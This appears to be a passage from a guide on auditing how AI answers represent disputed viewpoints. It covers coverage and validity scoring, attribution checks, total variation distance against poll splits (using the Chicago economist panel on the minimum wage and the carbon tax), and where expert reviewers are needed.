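Suppose an answer lists three views: a higher minimum wage reduces employment, it has no noticeable effect on employment, and it makes every worker better off. The first two match positions in the Chicago panel's vote, but the answer omits the panel's other position, "uncertain", so its coverage is 2/3. Its validity is also 2/3, because the third view matches no position in the vote. If the reference set had come from one paper by each camp, the answer would have full coverage. If it had come from a poll of the public, the third view might well have counted as valid.

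The same answer can therefore score differently depending on who judges the views. The review recommends validating an automated judge against people's judgments, especially on perspectives it may have little information about.

Coverage and validity scores don't measure whether an answer attributes views to the right people. If the opening example swapped its two pairs of economists, it would contain the same views but attribute each to people who reject it, and only the attribution check would catch the error.

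### Comparing the stated weight with a survey

Mentioning a view is easier than giving it the right weight. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared the values in models' reasoning about clinical cases with those physicians preferred. The models scored 0.85 for mentioning the relevant values but only 0.62 for emphasis, because they consistently favoured some of them.

Where a poll exists, an auditor can measure how far the split an answer implies is from the poll's. The October review lists total variation distance among the suitable measures. It is half the sum of the gaps between the two splits' shares, which equals the proportion of people who would have to change position to turn one split into the other. An answer that presents two equal camps implies a split of 50, 0 and 50. That is about 27 points from the Chicago panel's split of 38, 27 and 36 on the minimum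 wage, and 48 points from its split of 93, 5 and 2 on the carbon tax.

The distance can be small even when the model leaves out a position. In the review's example, people choose three answers in the proportions 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and a model gives 70, 30 and 0. The distance is 10 points, but the model has dropped an answer that one person in ten chose. The auditor should therefore check for missing positions as well as measuring the distance.

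Most answers use words instead of percentages, and readers may disagree about what "many economists" implies. The most direct solution is for an auditor to put Koehler's question to a few people who have just read the answer: how many of 20 further economists would agree? If they estimate 10 out of 20 on the carbon tax, the answer has misled them, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

### Which checks need an expert

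A program can split an answer into claims, test the links, search for quotations and label which documents support each claim. A person can then recheck a sample of the labels. An answer with 20 claims and five sources has 100 claim-source pairs to label, so one person could check every pair in a single important answer. A careful reader without training in the field can usually confirm that a named person said what the answer reports.

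An expert has to decide whether a question is settled and whether a contradicting document is good enough to count. Without those decisions, nobody can tell whether a one-sided answer is a fault or whether a high conflict ratio reflects a real dispute. An expert may also see that two findings are compatible when a program could easily label them a contradiction. In the earlier example of the state with 1,000 people, "employment fell" and "the share of people in work rose" were both true.

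The reference set should come from several experts in different camps, because any one expert may leave out positions they don't take seriously. The experts' estimates of how opinion in the field divides should not replace a poll, since they often misjudge their colleagues' opinions.

An auditor could also use OvertonBench's rating question with experts, by showing the answer to someone from each camp and asking how well it represents their perspective. The auditor could then ask which sentence they would change. In the opening example, Dube or Lindner would probably point to "no effect". Raters may mark an answer down because it includes a strong objection to their position, so the auditor should check each proposed change against the documents before accepting it.
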